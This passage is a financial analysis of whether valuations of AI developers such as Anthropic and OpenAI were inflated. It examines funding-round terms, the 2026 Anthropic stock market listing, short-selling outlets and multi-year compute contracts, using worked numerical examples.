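| Money back in a stock market listing too | $100m | 56% |
| Twice the money back if someone buys the company | $100m | 94% |

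Smaller rounds overstate the value more, because the protection covers only a few shares while the valuation spreads their price over all of them.

The payments company Square raised $150m in October 2014 at a valuation of $6bn, promising the new investors a 20% profit if it listed. Gornall and Strebulaev's model estimates that Square was then worth $2.2bn. Square listed 13 months later at a valuation of $2.66bn and had to give those investors $93m of extra shares. A valuation can also rise while a company loses value. In August 2008, during the financial crisis and after several failed launches, the rocket company SpaceX raised money at a valuation 36% higher than before by promising investors twice their money back. The model estimates that SpaceX's value had fallen by 67%.

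The 48% depends on several assumptions. The median overstatement in the 2017 version was 37%, and it falls to 23% if companies always choose between a sale and a listing to benefit ordinary shareholders. The method also assumes that the newest investors paid a fair price for their shares. It therefore measures only the effect of contract terms, and any overstatement from excessive optimism would be additional.

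Anthropic's valuation was probably overstated by much less than 48%. Forge's record shows that investors in the May round got plain terms, with a right to their money back once and equal ranking with earlier investors. These rights matter mainly if another company buys Anthropic at a low price, and a company of that size is far more likely to go public. Gornall and Strebulaev estimated an overstatement of 12% for Uber, which was also very large and gave its latest investors few extra rights.

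OpenAI's earlier rounds had unusual conditions. For example, SoftBank, the Japanese investment group that led the $40bn round of March 2025, could cut the total to $20bn if OpenAI did not restructure as a more conventional company by the end of the year. Investors will pay more per share if they can withdraw part of their money, so a valuation on those terms overstates what they would have paid without that option.

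### The winner's curse

Suppose that a company is really worth $800bn, but nobody knows this. It invites nine fund managers, who each study it and make an honest estimate:

$500bn, $600bn, $700bn, $750bn, $800bn, $850bn, $900bn, $1,000bn and $1,100bn.

The managers' average estimate, $800bn, is exactly right. If the company needs three managers to buy, it can charge as much as the third-highest estimate, $900bn, which is 12.5% too much. If it finds nine more managers with the same spread of estimates and still needs only three, the price can rise to $1,000bn. The typical estimate has not changed, but the company can now fill the round with more optimistic managers.

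This is the winner's curse that Miller described for shares. Experienced bidders can allow for it by offering less, as the rational traders in Diamond and Verrecchia's model allow for missing pessimists. This is harder in a private round than at an auction, because an investor may not know how many others the company approached or how many declined.

As with very large listed companies, the bias is weaker when more buyers are needed. If the company needed six of the first nine managers, it could charge no more than $750bn. Anthropic's $65bn round needed dozens of large investors, so the bias was probably smaller than in an ordinary start-up's round, where one enthusiast may be enough. OpenAI's November round needed far less money, so its valuation is weaker evidence.

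In a survey that Gornall and Strebulaev cite, 91% of venture capitalists said that start-ups valued above $1bn were overvalued. This suggests that awareness of the problem has not been enough to remove it. It doesn't show that the respondents had overpaid, since each may have been thinking of companies that other investors had funded.

### Investors who also sell to the company

Some of the largest investors in AI developers also sell them chips or cloud computing, so they can profit from investing even if the shares turn out to be worth less than they paid.

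Suppose a chip maker invests $10bn in an AI developer, which spends all of it on the chip maker's products. If 60% of the price of a chip is profit, the chip maker earns $6bn on the sale and breaks even as long as the shares are worth $4bn. It could therefore accept a valuation two and a half times as high as its own estimate. Overpaying makes sense only if the developer would not have bought the chips anyway. If the developer already has enough money and wants every chip it can get, the investment does not increase its spending, so the chip maker has no reason to overpay.

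OpenAI's March 2026 round raised $122bn at a valuation of $852bn. Amazon had committed $50bn and Nvidia $30bn, so about two-thirds of the money came from companies that supply OpenAI with computing power. In Anthropic's May round, $15bn from cloud companies made up 23% of the total, and the memory-chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix bought an undisclosed amount. Four investment firms that don't sell chips led that round, so the suppliers probably had less influence on the price.

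In November, seven suppliers, including Google, Nvidia and AMD, bought $26bn of Anthropic's shares alongside its stock market listing. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Adding it Up*, explains that each had agreed in advance to spend a fixed sum at whatever price the listing set, so their purchases provide no evidence about the right price. Anthropic owes one of the seven, Broadcom, about $125bn in rent over five years, and owes Microsoft at least $47bn by 2033. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can tie $30bn of funding to Anthropic's revenue targets.

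Investors also gain on paper when a new round raises the price of shares they already own. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* notes that Amazon raised the value of its Anthropic preferred shares by $50.5bn in the second quarter of 2026. Such estimates leave a lot of room for judgement. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out a $15.7bn gap between two valuations of notes that Amazon could convert into Anthropic shares. In autumn 2026, Amazon valued the notes at $146.2bn, while Anthropic valued them at $130.5bn.

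Suppliers may also be better informed than ordinary funds, because a cloud company can see how much computing a developer uses and how fast that is growing, while a fund has to take those figures largely on trust. So a supplier's investment is weak evidence about price but better evidence that demand for the product is real.

### Valuations and revenue

The table lists the two companies' main rounds and share sales alongside their annualised revenue, which is roughly the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12. Anthropic's valuations and amounts raised come from Forge. The revenue figures come from company statements and press reports, and those before 2025 are approximate.

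| Round | Raised | Valuation | Annualised revenue | Valuation ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | | | | |
| May 2023 | $0.4bn | $4.6bn | under $0.1bn | over 45 |
| October 2023 | $1bn | $14.6bn | about $0.1bn | about 150 |
| March 2024 | $0.3bn | $18.4bn | $0.1bn to $0.3bn | 60 to 180 |
| November 2024 | $2.8bn | $41bn | about $1bn | 41 |
| March 2025 | $4.5bn | $61.5bn | about $1.4bn | 44 |
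| September 2025 | $13bn | $183bn | $5bn | 37 |
| February 2026 | $30bn | $380bn | $14bn | 27 |
| May 2026 | $65bn | $965bn | $47bn | 21 |
| **OpenAI** | | | | |
| January 2023 | $10bn | about $29bn | under $0.1bn | over 290 |
| Early 2024 (staff share sale) | – | $86bn | about $2bn | 43 |
| October 2024 | $6.6bn | $157bn | about $4bn | 39 |
| March 2025 | $40bn | $300bn | about $6bn | 50 |
| October 2025 (staff share sale) | $6.6bn | $500bn | about $13bn | 38 |
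| March 2026 | $122bn | $852bn | about $24bn | 36 |
| November 2026 | $15bn by 12 November | $1,250bn | – | – |

Revenue growth more than accounts for the rise in both companies' valuations since early 2025. Between March 2025 and May 2026, Anthropic's valuation rose about 16-fold while its revenue rose about 34-fold. If investors had still paid 44 times revenue, as they did in March 2025, they would have valued the company at more than $2,000bn. Between March 2025 and March 2026, OpenAI's valuation rose 2.8-fold and its revenue about fourfold. Investors were paying less per dollar of revenue, so growing enthusiasm cannot explain the rise.

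The prices could still be wrong. Investors pay many times a company's revenue because they expect the revenue to grow, so the multiple should fall as growth arrives. A constant bias would also not show up in these comparisons. If the absence of short sellers had made every valuation in the table 25% too high, the percentage increases would be unchanged.

Annualised revenue can mislead too, because it assumes that customers will keep spending as they did in the latest month. But Anthropic's figure held up well. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus, reports third-quarter revenue of $16.8bn, 45% more than in the second quarter. Second-quarter revenue was therefore about $11.6bn, or $46bn a year, close to the $47bn that Anthropic announced in May.

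### Where doubters could trade

People who thought these valuations too high had some ways to act on that view before a listing. The simplest, for those who already owned shares, was to sell them. Staff and early investors can sell privately, either in sales that the company organises or through marketplaces such as Forge, usually only to buyers with high incomes or large savings. Pessimists who own no shares cannot use this option.

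Forced sales occasionally test private prices. The failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX had owned about 8% of Anthropic, and in 2024 the managers of its bankruptcy sold most of the stake for $884m, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1, Reconstructed From the Public Record*, whose publisher holds Anthropic shares. The buyers paid about $30 a share, the same price as in that year's funding round, even though the seller had little choice. By May 2026 the price was almost 20 times as high, so in hindsight the market had priced Anthropic far too low, even though it had no short sellers.

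In October 2025, OpenAI reportedly let staff sell up to about $10bn of shares at a $500bn valuation, and they sold $6.6bn. Staff have inside knowledge, so their decision not to sell more is mild evidence that they didn't think the price was absurdly high, though some may have kept their shares for tax reasons or out of loyalty.

Members of the public could buy closed-end funds, which issue a fixed number of shares that trade on an exchange, at prices that can be above or below the value of the fund's assets. Destiny Tech100, which owned shares in SpaceX, OpenAI and other private companies, listed in March 2024 with assets of about $4.84 a share. Within two weeks its price passed $100, more than 20 times that. If the same premium applied to every holding, SpaceX, the fund's largest, would have been worth almost $4trn, compared with a recent valuation of about $180bn. The fund's price fell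 by more than 80% over the following months. At the peak its shares were worth about $1.1bn in total, so a few thousand enthusiasts could have held them all.

In June 2025 the brokerage Robinhood gave customers in Europe tokens linked to OpenAI and SpaceX shares, worth about $1.5m in total. OpenAI said that the tokens were not OpenAI shares and that it had not approved them. The value of such a token depends on the issuer owning the shares, or a claim on them, and passing on any gains. Its price can therefore include a discount for the risk that the issuer does not pay, as well as a premium for scarcity.

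Perpetual futures come closest to a real short sale. These contracts follow the price of an asset, never expire, and let traders bet on a fall as easily as on a rise. Cryptocurrency exchanges began to offer them on unlisted companies in 2025. When optimism pushes a contract above its reference price, buyers pay sellers a regular fee. Pessimists therefore receive a fee for holding their position, whereas short sellers of scarce shares have to pay to borrow them.

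Traders keep a bitcoin contract near bitcoin's price by selling the contract and buying bitcoin when the contract gets too expensive. Hardly anyone can do this for an unlisted company, because its shares are hard to buy. The reference price is also uncertain, because it has to come from a funding round that may be months old, a few private quotes, or the contract's own recent trading. If a contract on OpenAI trades 30% above the last round, the company may have gained value since then, or traders may be too optimistic. The sums on these exchanges were also tiny compared with a $65bn round.

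An investor could instead short a listed company that owned a stake in one of the labs. Amazon's shares and notes amounted to almost a quarter of Anthropic, but Amazon is worth more than $2,000bn. If Anthropic had lost half its May valuation, Amazon's value would have dropped by only about 5%, so shorting Amazon is mainly a bet against online shopping and cloud computing.

These outlets could still reflect bad news. When Anthropic's third-quarter revenue became public, prediction markets implied that the company's value had fallen about 4%, by Mowshowitz's reading. But none of these outlets was large enough to hold down the price of a funding round.

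### The case for trusting the prices

The best defence of these valuations is that the buyers knew more than their critics. Investors in a private round can usually examine the company's accounts, contracts and customers before paying. Outsiders in May 2026 had to decide whether to believe Anthropic's claim of $47bn in annualised revenue, which its prospectus later supported. The prospectus also showed that Anthropic's operations had brought in $3.9bn of cash in the first half of the year, when many commentators assumed that AI developers were losing a lot of money. Investors' better information, rather than excess optimism, therefore explains some of the gap between their opinion and the public's.

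The buyers also risked large sums, though much of the money belonged to their clients. A venture fund's managers typically keep about 20% of the profits and bear little of the losses, which makes risky investments more attractive to them than to their clients.

Later prices have so far supported the buyers. Anthropic's annualised revenue reached about $81bn at the end of October, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). The November listing, which made short selling possible, valued the company at about $1,500bn, or 19 times revenue, a slightly lower multiple than in May. But investors were still excited about AI when the company listed, so the listing cannot show that the May price was right in the long run.

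Professional investors had doubts as well. In a June note for the data company PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) described Anthropic's quality as confirmed and its price as "pending".

Justifying the price also required much less than transformative AI. A buyer in May 2026 who wanted a return of 12% a year for five years would need Anthropic to be worth about $1,700bn in 2031, ignoring any new shares. If Anthropic then kept 30% of its revenue as profit and investors paid 25 times profit, it would need revenue of $227bn, or growth of 37% a year. If it kept only 15% because computing remained expensive, it would need $454bn, or growth of 57% a year. Alphabet's revenue in 2025 was about $400bn. Both targets are demanding for an ordinary company, but investors could believe in either without expecting AI to speed up economic growth.

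The return on an investment in an AI company depends heavily on its near-term revenue. In an October note, Cape Fear Advisors considered a buyer who paid $2,000bn for Anthropic, a price then under discussion for the listing, and assumed that after 2027 its revenue would grow as fast as Alphabet's did in its best decade. If revenue reached $193bn in 2027, the buyer would earn 11% to 14% a year over ten years. If it reached $82bn, the buyer would earn 2% to 5%, no better than a government bond. Two investors with the same view of AI in 2035 could therefore disagree about the price by hundreds of billions of dollars if they expected different revenue in 2027.

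## Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, just under six months after private investors had valued the company at $965bn. After the listing, some staff could immediately sell their shares to anyone, early backers could sell later in stages, and doubters could short the shares or buy puts. If the private price had depended on doubters being unable to bet against the company, the price should have fallen once they could.

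### The price from May to December

Anthropic planned to sell 825m shares at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November. The next day it sold 980m at $83. The banks running the sale then used an option to buy 147m more, bringing the total to 1.127bn shares for $93.5bn (Anthropic, 2026), the largest listing on record.

The table shows what happened next. The closing prices for 20 November and 4 December come from MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Anthropic's ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (2026). The other trading prices come from Faridi's *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (2026).

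| Date | Price per share | Value, counting all potential shares | Value, counting only issued shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November, offer price | $83.00 | $1,500bn | $1,110bn |
| 19 November, opening | $111.50 | $2,020bn | $1,490bn |
| 19 November, highest | $115.10 | $2,080bn | $1,540bn |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | $1,760bn | $1,300bn |
| 20 November, close | $88.30 | $1,600bn | $1,180bn |
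| 24 November, lowest | $75.61 | $1,370bn | $1,010bn |
| 24 November, close | $81.91 | $1,480bn | $1,100bn |
| 4 December, close | $91.88 | $1,660bn | $1,230bn |

Anthropic had about 13.4bn shares in issue after the listing. The widely reported value of $1,500bn implies about 18bn, because it also counts shares that the company may have to issue to staff and holders of convertible notes. Newspapers used both counts. *Anthropic stock sinks 8.5% as AI selloff swamps record-setting IPO* (Almazora, 2026) includes two Reuters figures for the same day, $1,600bn and $1,200bn, which would be gains of 66% and 24% on May's $965bn.

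A fair comparison requires counting shares the same way on both dates. Dividing $965bn by the May price of $589.01 gives 1.64bn shares. Excluding the new shares it sold in November, Anthropic had about 16.7bn on the wider count, roughly ten times as many. This suggests that Anthropic had split its shares ten for one and that both the $965bn and the $1,500bn valuations were based on the wider count. If so, the May price was equivalent to $58.90 after the split, and the offer price was 41% higher. The headline valuation rose by 55%, but the $1,500bn included about $118bn that investors had just paid for new shares.

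On this basis, the public price stayed well above the May private price. It was 28% higher at its lowest point, on 24 November, and 56% higher on 4 December.

Revenue had grown about as fast as the company's value. On 4 December public investors valued the company at 20.5 times its annualised revenue at the end of October, the same multiple as private investors had in May. Some reports give a figure of 40 times sales, based on revenue over the previous 12 months, which is much lower for a company growing this fast.

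They were arguably getting less for it. Revenue rose 47% between the second and third quarters, to $17.0bn, after rising 144% the quarter before (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974m to a loss of $567m, mainly because it rented $5.0bn of computing power at short notice, at much higher prices than under its long contracts. Mowshowitz attributed the slower growth partly to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with its rivals', and expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter.

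Anthropic's share price did not collapse as soon as the public could sell, as it would have under the simplest account of inflated funding rounds. But a listing also lets in optimistic buyers whom the company never invited to a funding round, and their buying can hide an error in the private price.

The example company is priced at $1,434bn because the most optimistic fifth of investors hold all its shares. If a listing doubles the number of possible buyers, with the same spread of opinion, the most optimistic tenth can hold every share. The marginal buyer's probability then rises from 42% to 46%, and the price rises to $1,542bn. If short sellers then add a tenth to the supply of shares, the price falls only to $1,531bn. This is still 7% above the private price, which was already too high.

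### How few shares could trade

The 1.127bn shares that Anthropic and its founders sold were 8.4% of the issued shares and 6.2% of the wider count. Other holders may sell in stages over about a year, according to a MarketWatch article by the fund manager Michael Kramer. Unusually, staff and directors other than the founders could sell up to 315m shares on the first day of trading.

| Date | Shares released | Total that can trade | Share of the wider count |
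|---|---|---|---|
| Listing | 1,127m | 1,127m | 6% |
| First day of trading (staff and directors) | up to 315m | 1,442m | 8% |
| 15 December | up to 303m | 1,745m | 10% |
| 5 January | 303m | 2,048m | 11% |
| 19 January | 353m | 2,401m | 13% |
| 2 February | 353m | 2,754m | 15% |
| Shortly after the annual results | 1,700m | 4,454m | 25% |

Every price up to 4 December therefore came from a market in which holders of more than nine-tenths of the company could not sell. At that day's price, the shares due for release after the annual results would be worth about $156bn, far more than the whole listing raised.

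Holders don't have to sell, and Kramer notes that some of these shares may never reach the market. But the extra supply could lower the price, as it apparently did for internet shares when their lock-ups ended. If the small float has substantially raised Anthropic's share price, the shares should lag behind other AI shares around 15 December and especially after the annual results. If they keep pace while the number of tradable shares quadruples, the small float was probably not important.

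Brokers' rules also kept some tradable shares off the market. Almazora reports that Fidelity bars customers from future offerings if they sell newly listed shares within 15 days, with a six-month ban for the first violation. Robinhood may block customers for 60 days if they sell within 30 days. Jay Ritter, who studies listings at the University of Florida, told CNBC that one purpose of such rules is to discourage people who buy only for a quick profit, since their selling could push the price down. The rules work like a short lock-up for small investors, though Schwab had no such rule for Anthropic's listing.

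Small investors were too few to set the price alone. Only 0.2% of Vanguard's self-directed customers bought Anthropic on the first day, and the median buyer spent about $1,950. It would take about 48 million buyers of that size to hold the $93.5bn of shares in the offering. Individuals traded about $772m of the shares that day, out of a total of 857m shares worth more than $80bn. By contrast, individuals owned more than half of the Palm shares that 3Com had not kept. Anthropic's marginal buyer was almost certainly a large fund with analysts, so simple ignorance is a less likely explanation for any overpricing.

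Index funds buy shares regardless of price. The index company MSCI planned to add Anthropic to its main global indexes at the end of November. *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (Dina, 2026) cites an estimate by the analytics firm Intropic that index funds could buy up to 30% of the shares on offer. Their purchases leave fewer shares for other investors, which supports the price. But index funds often lend their shares, so they may also make Anthropic easier to short.

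### Ways to bet against Anthropic

Within days of the listing, pessimists had several ways to bet against the stock. *Anthropic short interest climbs as IPO lockup expiry nears*, on Investing.com, reports that traders were increasing their short positions as the first lockup release approached. If the fee to borrow shares stays low as short sales rise, the price should be close to what a two-sided market would set. If the fee rises too, pessimists are competing for scarce shares, as they did with Palm.

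Traders could also use options by 24 November, the fourth day of trading, whereas Palm's options took about two weeks to appear. According to Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026), traders had exchanged almost 500,000 contracts by noon. At the standard 100 shares per contract, these covered about 50m shares, equal to 4% of the number sold in the listing. Puts outnumbered calls by about three to two.

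The largest trade was a $7.5m purchase of puts that let the buyer sell shares at $75 until mid-December. The shares were at $77 and the puts cost $6.85 a share, so the price had to fall below about $68 for the trade to make money. That is expensive for less than a month, but calls were expensive too. The buyer of a call at $85 until mid-January needed the price to rise 19% to make money. Option prices implied a typical daily move of about 6%, and such large swings make both puts and calls more expensive.

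Large traders were also selling puts at $120 for about $40 each, a trade that makes money if the shares stay above $80. Some of the heavy trading in puts therefore came from people betting that the price would not fall that far. The 2008 ban had inflated prices mainly for companies without options, and options on Anthropic's shares began trading in its first week.

Inverse funds, which rise when a share falls, let small investors bet against a company without borrowing anything themselves. By 22 November the fund company Leverage Shares by Themes, which published *How to Short Anthropic (ANT)* (2026), was promoting two of them. 24/7 Wall St.'s *ANTY (ANTY) Stock Price, News & Analysis* shows another fund up 27% around noon on 24 November. Anthropic's shares had fallen by up to 13% that morning, so the fund was apparently designed to move twice as much as the shares each day, in the opposite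 direction.

Such funds suit one-day bets, but someone who thinks Anthropic will disappoint by 2030 can't sensibly use them to bet on it. Suppose a share falls from $100 to $80 one day and returns to $100 the next. A fund that returns twice the opposite of the share's daily move gains 40% on the first day and loses 50% on the second, so an investor who put in $100 has $70 left although the share price has not changed. If Anthropic's shares stayed as volatile as option prices implied and ended a month where they began, the fund would lose about 20%. The banks that supply these funds usually have to short the shares themselves, so the funds also depend on someone lending shares.

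### The fall from the opening price

The clearest sign of a one-sided market came in the first hours of trading. Buyers at the opening paid $111.50, and four trading days later the shares closed 27% lower, at $81.91. Buyers in the offering did not receive their shares until 20 November, so owners had few to lend to short sellers on the first day. Many of those buyers also risked penalties if they sold. Optimists who had missed out on the offering could therefore bid up the price, with little to hold it down except sales by staff.

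Other AI shares were also volatile that week. On 20 November Nvidia and AMD each fell more than 13%, while Anthropic fell about 9%. The main American share indexes were 10% below their October peaks. Almazora attributes the sell-off to worries about the removal of Jensen Huang as Nvidia's chief executive earlier in the month, public hostility to data centres, rising interest rates, and whether more than $1,000bn of AI spending in 2026 would pay off. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*, also cites the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections, which could make new data centres harder to approve, and Apple's plans for its own AI agent, which would compete with Anthropic's.

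Anthropic's shares fell the following Monday, 23 November, while those of other AI-related companies rose. Nvidia's board brought Huang back that day, and Nvidia's shares rose more than 30%. Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles*, found the cloud companies CoreWeave and Oracle up 21% and 12% that afternoon and the Nasdaq 100 index up almost 6%, while Anthropic was down 4%. Moadel argues that confidence in Nvidia helps CoreWeave and Oracle more directly because they sell the computing power that Anthropic rents. That could explain a smaller rise, but it hardly explains a fall, since Anthropic also needs the data centres to be built.

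Anthropic's shares fell by as much as 13% on 24 November before recovering about half of the loss. Nvidia fell by about 7%, and no news about Anthropic clearly explained the difference. Dan Ives, an analyst quoted by Inquisitr, thought investors were moving money into other companies. Peter Andersen of Andersen Capital Management told Reuters that the shares had probably come to market overpriced and that "it is now the real price discovery".

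Andersen's explanation fits the opening price better than the offer price. On 4 December the shares rose 11% and closed above $83 again. The opening price was 21% above that close and 36% above the close on 24 November. Both gaps are close to the 5% to 30% range that earlier studies support for shares that are hard to short, though the price at any single moment is a poor measure of what a share is worth. The more moderate offer price came from large investors, who tell the banks how many shares they want at each price and can decline to buy.

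The banks may also have contributed to the timing. Banks usually sell the extra shares in an offering at the start, before they have them. If the price falls below the offer price, they buy those shares in the market, which supports the price. Otherwise, they buy them from the company. Anthropic's banks had taken all 147m extra shares from the company by 20 November, so they probably had no reason to buy in the market when the price dropped below $83 on 24 November.

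### The SpaceX listing in June

SpaceX, which makes AI models as well as rockets, had listed on 12 June at a valuation of $1,770bn (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). It raised $85.7bn in all, about 4.8% of that valuation, so its float was slightly smaller than Anthropic's. None of its existing owners sold shares in the offering (The Standard, *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*), whereas Anthropic's founders sold 23.6m shares for almost $2bn, about 2% of their company's offering.

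| | SpaceX | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| First day of trading | 12 June | 19 November |
| Valuation at the offer price | $1,770bn | $1,500bn |
| Money raised from the public | $85.7bn | $93.5bn |
| Raised, as a percentage of the valuation | 4.8% | 6.2% |
| Vanguard's self-directed customers who bought on the first day | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Trading days until the price fell below the offer price | 21 | 4 |

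SpaceX's shares stayed above their offer price for longer than Anthropic's, which fits with SpaceX's smaller float and larger following among small investors. But Anthropic also listed during a sell-off, and we can't tell from two companies which difference mattered. Facebook's shares fell below their offer price on the second day of trading in 2012, and the company went on to become one of the most valuable in the world.

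SpaceX's shares also lost their early gains about a month after the listing, long before a customary 180-day lock-up would have ended. A new listing can therefore fall below its offer price without heavy insider selling, and Anthropic's slide in November is weak evidence of how its own lock-up releases will affect its share price.

### What the prospectus said about AI research

The most important public information about AI progress in this period came from Anthropic's filings. According to Mowshowitz, the prospectus of 26 October described the core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning that AI improves its own successors. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities. On 2 November the company added a warning that it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

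Three days later, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The estimate was based on Anthropic's internal data and staff interviews, and METR's researchers attributed much of the gain to help from AI. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR worked with data supplied over about 11 weeks.

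On 10 November, in a second amendment, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models (quoted in Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, in the safety report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, since the safety report concerned a single model and the amendment concerned the direction of the company's research.

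So investors had this information more than a week before they could buy shares on the exchange. The public price has reflected their view of it from the start, and there is no earlier market price to show its effect. Anthropic then increased the size of the offering and priced it above the planned range, but revenue growth alone might explain both decisions.

The daily moves after the listing had little to do with AI timelines. Investors reacted to who would run Nvidia, whether Apple would become a rival, how high interest rates might go, and the possibility of fewer data centres. The first two mainly affect which companies will profit, and the third affects how much future profits are worth today. Only the last has much to do with when AI will reach a given level of ability, because less computing power could slow research. Nvidia's shares are among the easiest in the world to short, yet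 they fell 13% and rose 30% on consecutive trading days, when hardly anybody could have learned much about AI timelines.

Investors may have believed everything Anthropic wrote about AI research and still seen little reason to pay more for its shares. Meeting the threshold brings extra safety rules, which could slow the company down. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also called in September for the whole industry to slow down. Faster research also uses more computing power, and Anthropic had committed to spend about $895bn on computing and infrastructure, roughly 11 times its annualised revenue in October.

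Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as also warning that Anthropic would lose to its rivals if it failed to close the loop. If every leading developer succeeds at about the same time, they may compete most of the gains away to customers, leaving Anthropic's shareholders no richer. If only Anthropic succeeds, $83 was very cheap. For an investor valuing the shares, when AI will transform research therefore matters less than how many companies will get there together.

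## Contracts for AI computing power

Nobody can short a compute contract, which is an agreement to buy or rent AI chips or data-centre capacity over several years. Anthropic's shares now trade every day, but its compute contracts, which are its largest commitments, do not. An outsider who thinks the buyer has committed to too much can only bet against the companies involved.

By 10 November 2026 Anthropic had reported $900.9bn of purchase and lease obligations, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). OpenAI told investors in February that it would spend around $600bn on computing by 2030, and a July presentation put the figure at $856bn, as Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. Such totals, which people often read as forecasts of demand for AI, combine money that a company owes whatever happens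 with money it may never have to pay.

### How firmly the deals bind

Under a take-or-pay contract, the buyer owes an agreed minimum even if it leaves the capacity idle. Anthropic has contracts like this with Google, Amazon and Microsoft. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the minimums as $121.3bn for Google, $110.0bn for Amazon and $44.9bn for Microsoft. According to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic can end the contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches the terms and fails to fix the breach, though it can also cancel any capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver.

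Anthropic's deals with SpaceX are much less binding. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $120.5bn to use Nvidia chips into 2029, or about $3.1bn a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity. After early 2027, either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. If Anthropic gave notice as soon as it could, it would owe roughly $15bn to $22bn from December 2026 onwards, less than a fifth of the maximum. When the deals were smaller, PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move to other suppliers would cost Anthropic a further $3bn to $5bn.

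Anthropic also expects to pay $125bn to $150bn for capacity on Google's own chips between 2028 and 2031. The sum depends on prices, delivery and other conditions, so Anthropic leaves it out of its table of commitments.

A letter of intent records what two companies plan to do and is usually not binding. In September 2025 Nvidia signed one to invest up to $100bn in OpenAI as OpenAI installed 10 gigawatts of Nvidia's systems. Data-centre capacity is usually measured by the electricity it uses, and a gigawatt costs around $42bn to build. By early 2026 the plan had shrunk to a $30bn purchase of shares, according to *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (Tech Times, 2026).

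The table shows what became of the main deals.

| Deal | Announced size | How it binds | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Oracle | $300bn over five years | Signed contract for capacity | One campus nearly complete, the next about to receive chips |
| OpenAI and Nvidia | Up to $100bn for 10 gigawatts | Letter of intent | Replaced by a $30bn share purchase; Nvidia separately guarantees up to $105bn on an Ohio site |
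| OpenAI and AMD | 6 gigawatts of chips | Purchase agreement, with AMD shares as a reward | First gigawatt due in the second half of 2026 |
| OpenAI and CoreWeave | Up to $22.4bn | Take-or-pay | CoreWeave has since signed other large customers, including Meta |
| Anthropic with Google, Amazon and Microsoft | At least $276.2bn | Take-or-pay | In force, with end dates from 2033 to 2036 |
| Anthropic and SpaceX | Up to $120.5bn | Cancellable after early 2027 | Full capacity due in December |
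| Anthropic and Google's chips | $125bn to $150bn | Conditional | Deliveries start in 2028 |

The largest single contract is between OpenAI and Oracle (Scott, 2026, *Oracle Moves To Silence Funding Doubts*). It averages $60bn a year, while OpenAI expects revenue of only about $36bn in 2026. Oracle said on 20 November that it had all the funding it needed to fulfil the contract. It added that its campus in Abilene, Texas, was nearly complete and that the handover of Nvidia's newest chips at the next site was on track for the coming weeks. Oracle has not yet collected most of the money.

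Announced totals can also shrink without anyone breaking a contract. In late 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of about $1,400bn of commitments over eight years. The $600bn figure followed within months, and the $856bn figure five months after that. The three cover different periods and possibly different kinds of spending, so differences in definition may explain part of the change. Even so, a forecast based on the first figure would have needed two revisions within a year.

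### What a promise is worth when the buyer can default

Even a binding contract can be a cheap bet for a buyer with little to lose. Suppose a company signs for $100bn of computing power. If demand for AI arrives, it gains $200bn after paying its bills. If demand doesn't arrive, it can default, which costs it $10bn. Signing pays on average if the probability *p* that demand arrives satisfies

*p* × 200 − (1 − *p*) × 10 > 0,

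which means that *p* has to exceed 10/210, or about 5%. A buyer liable for the whole sum would lose $100bn in the bad case, so it would need *p* to exceed 100/300, or 33%. An observer who sees only a signed contract for $100bn cannot tell whether the buyer thinks success is likely or is taking a long shot with other people's money.

The seller bears the other $90bn. If it earns $30bn profit when the buyer pays and loses $90bn when the buyer defaults, it needs to believe demand is at least 75% likely to arrive. If it can rent the unused capacity to someone else and loses only $40bn, it needs 57%. A seller that spends its own money on building is therefore giving stronger evidence than the buyer who signed. Nvidia is in this position. Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that the company's commitments to suppliers and customers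 reached $540bn in November, about 14 months of revenue at the latest quarter's pace. Nvidia is rich enough that it would have to honour those commitments.

A buyer with more assets loses more by defaulting. Anthropic had $131.9bn of cash and short-term investments at the end of September and raised roughly $118bn more when it listed. It owes $70.7bn in the 12 months after September. A company with about $250bn can't escape a $10bn bill by defaulting, so Anthropic is much closer to the 33% case than to the 5% case.

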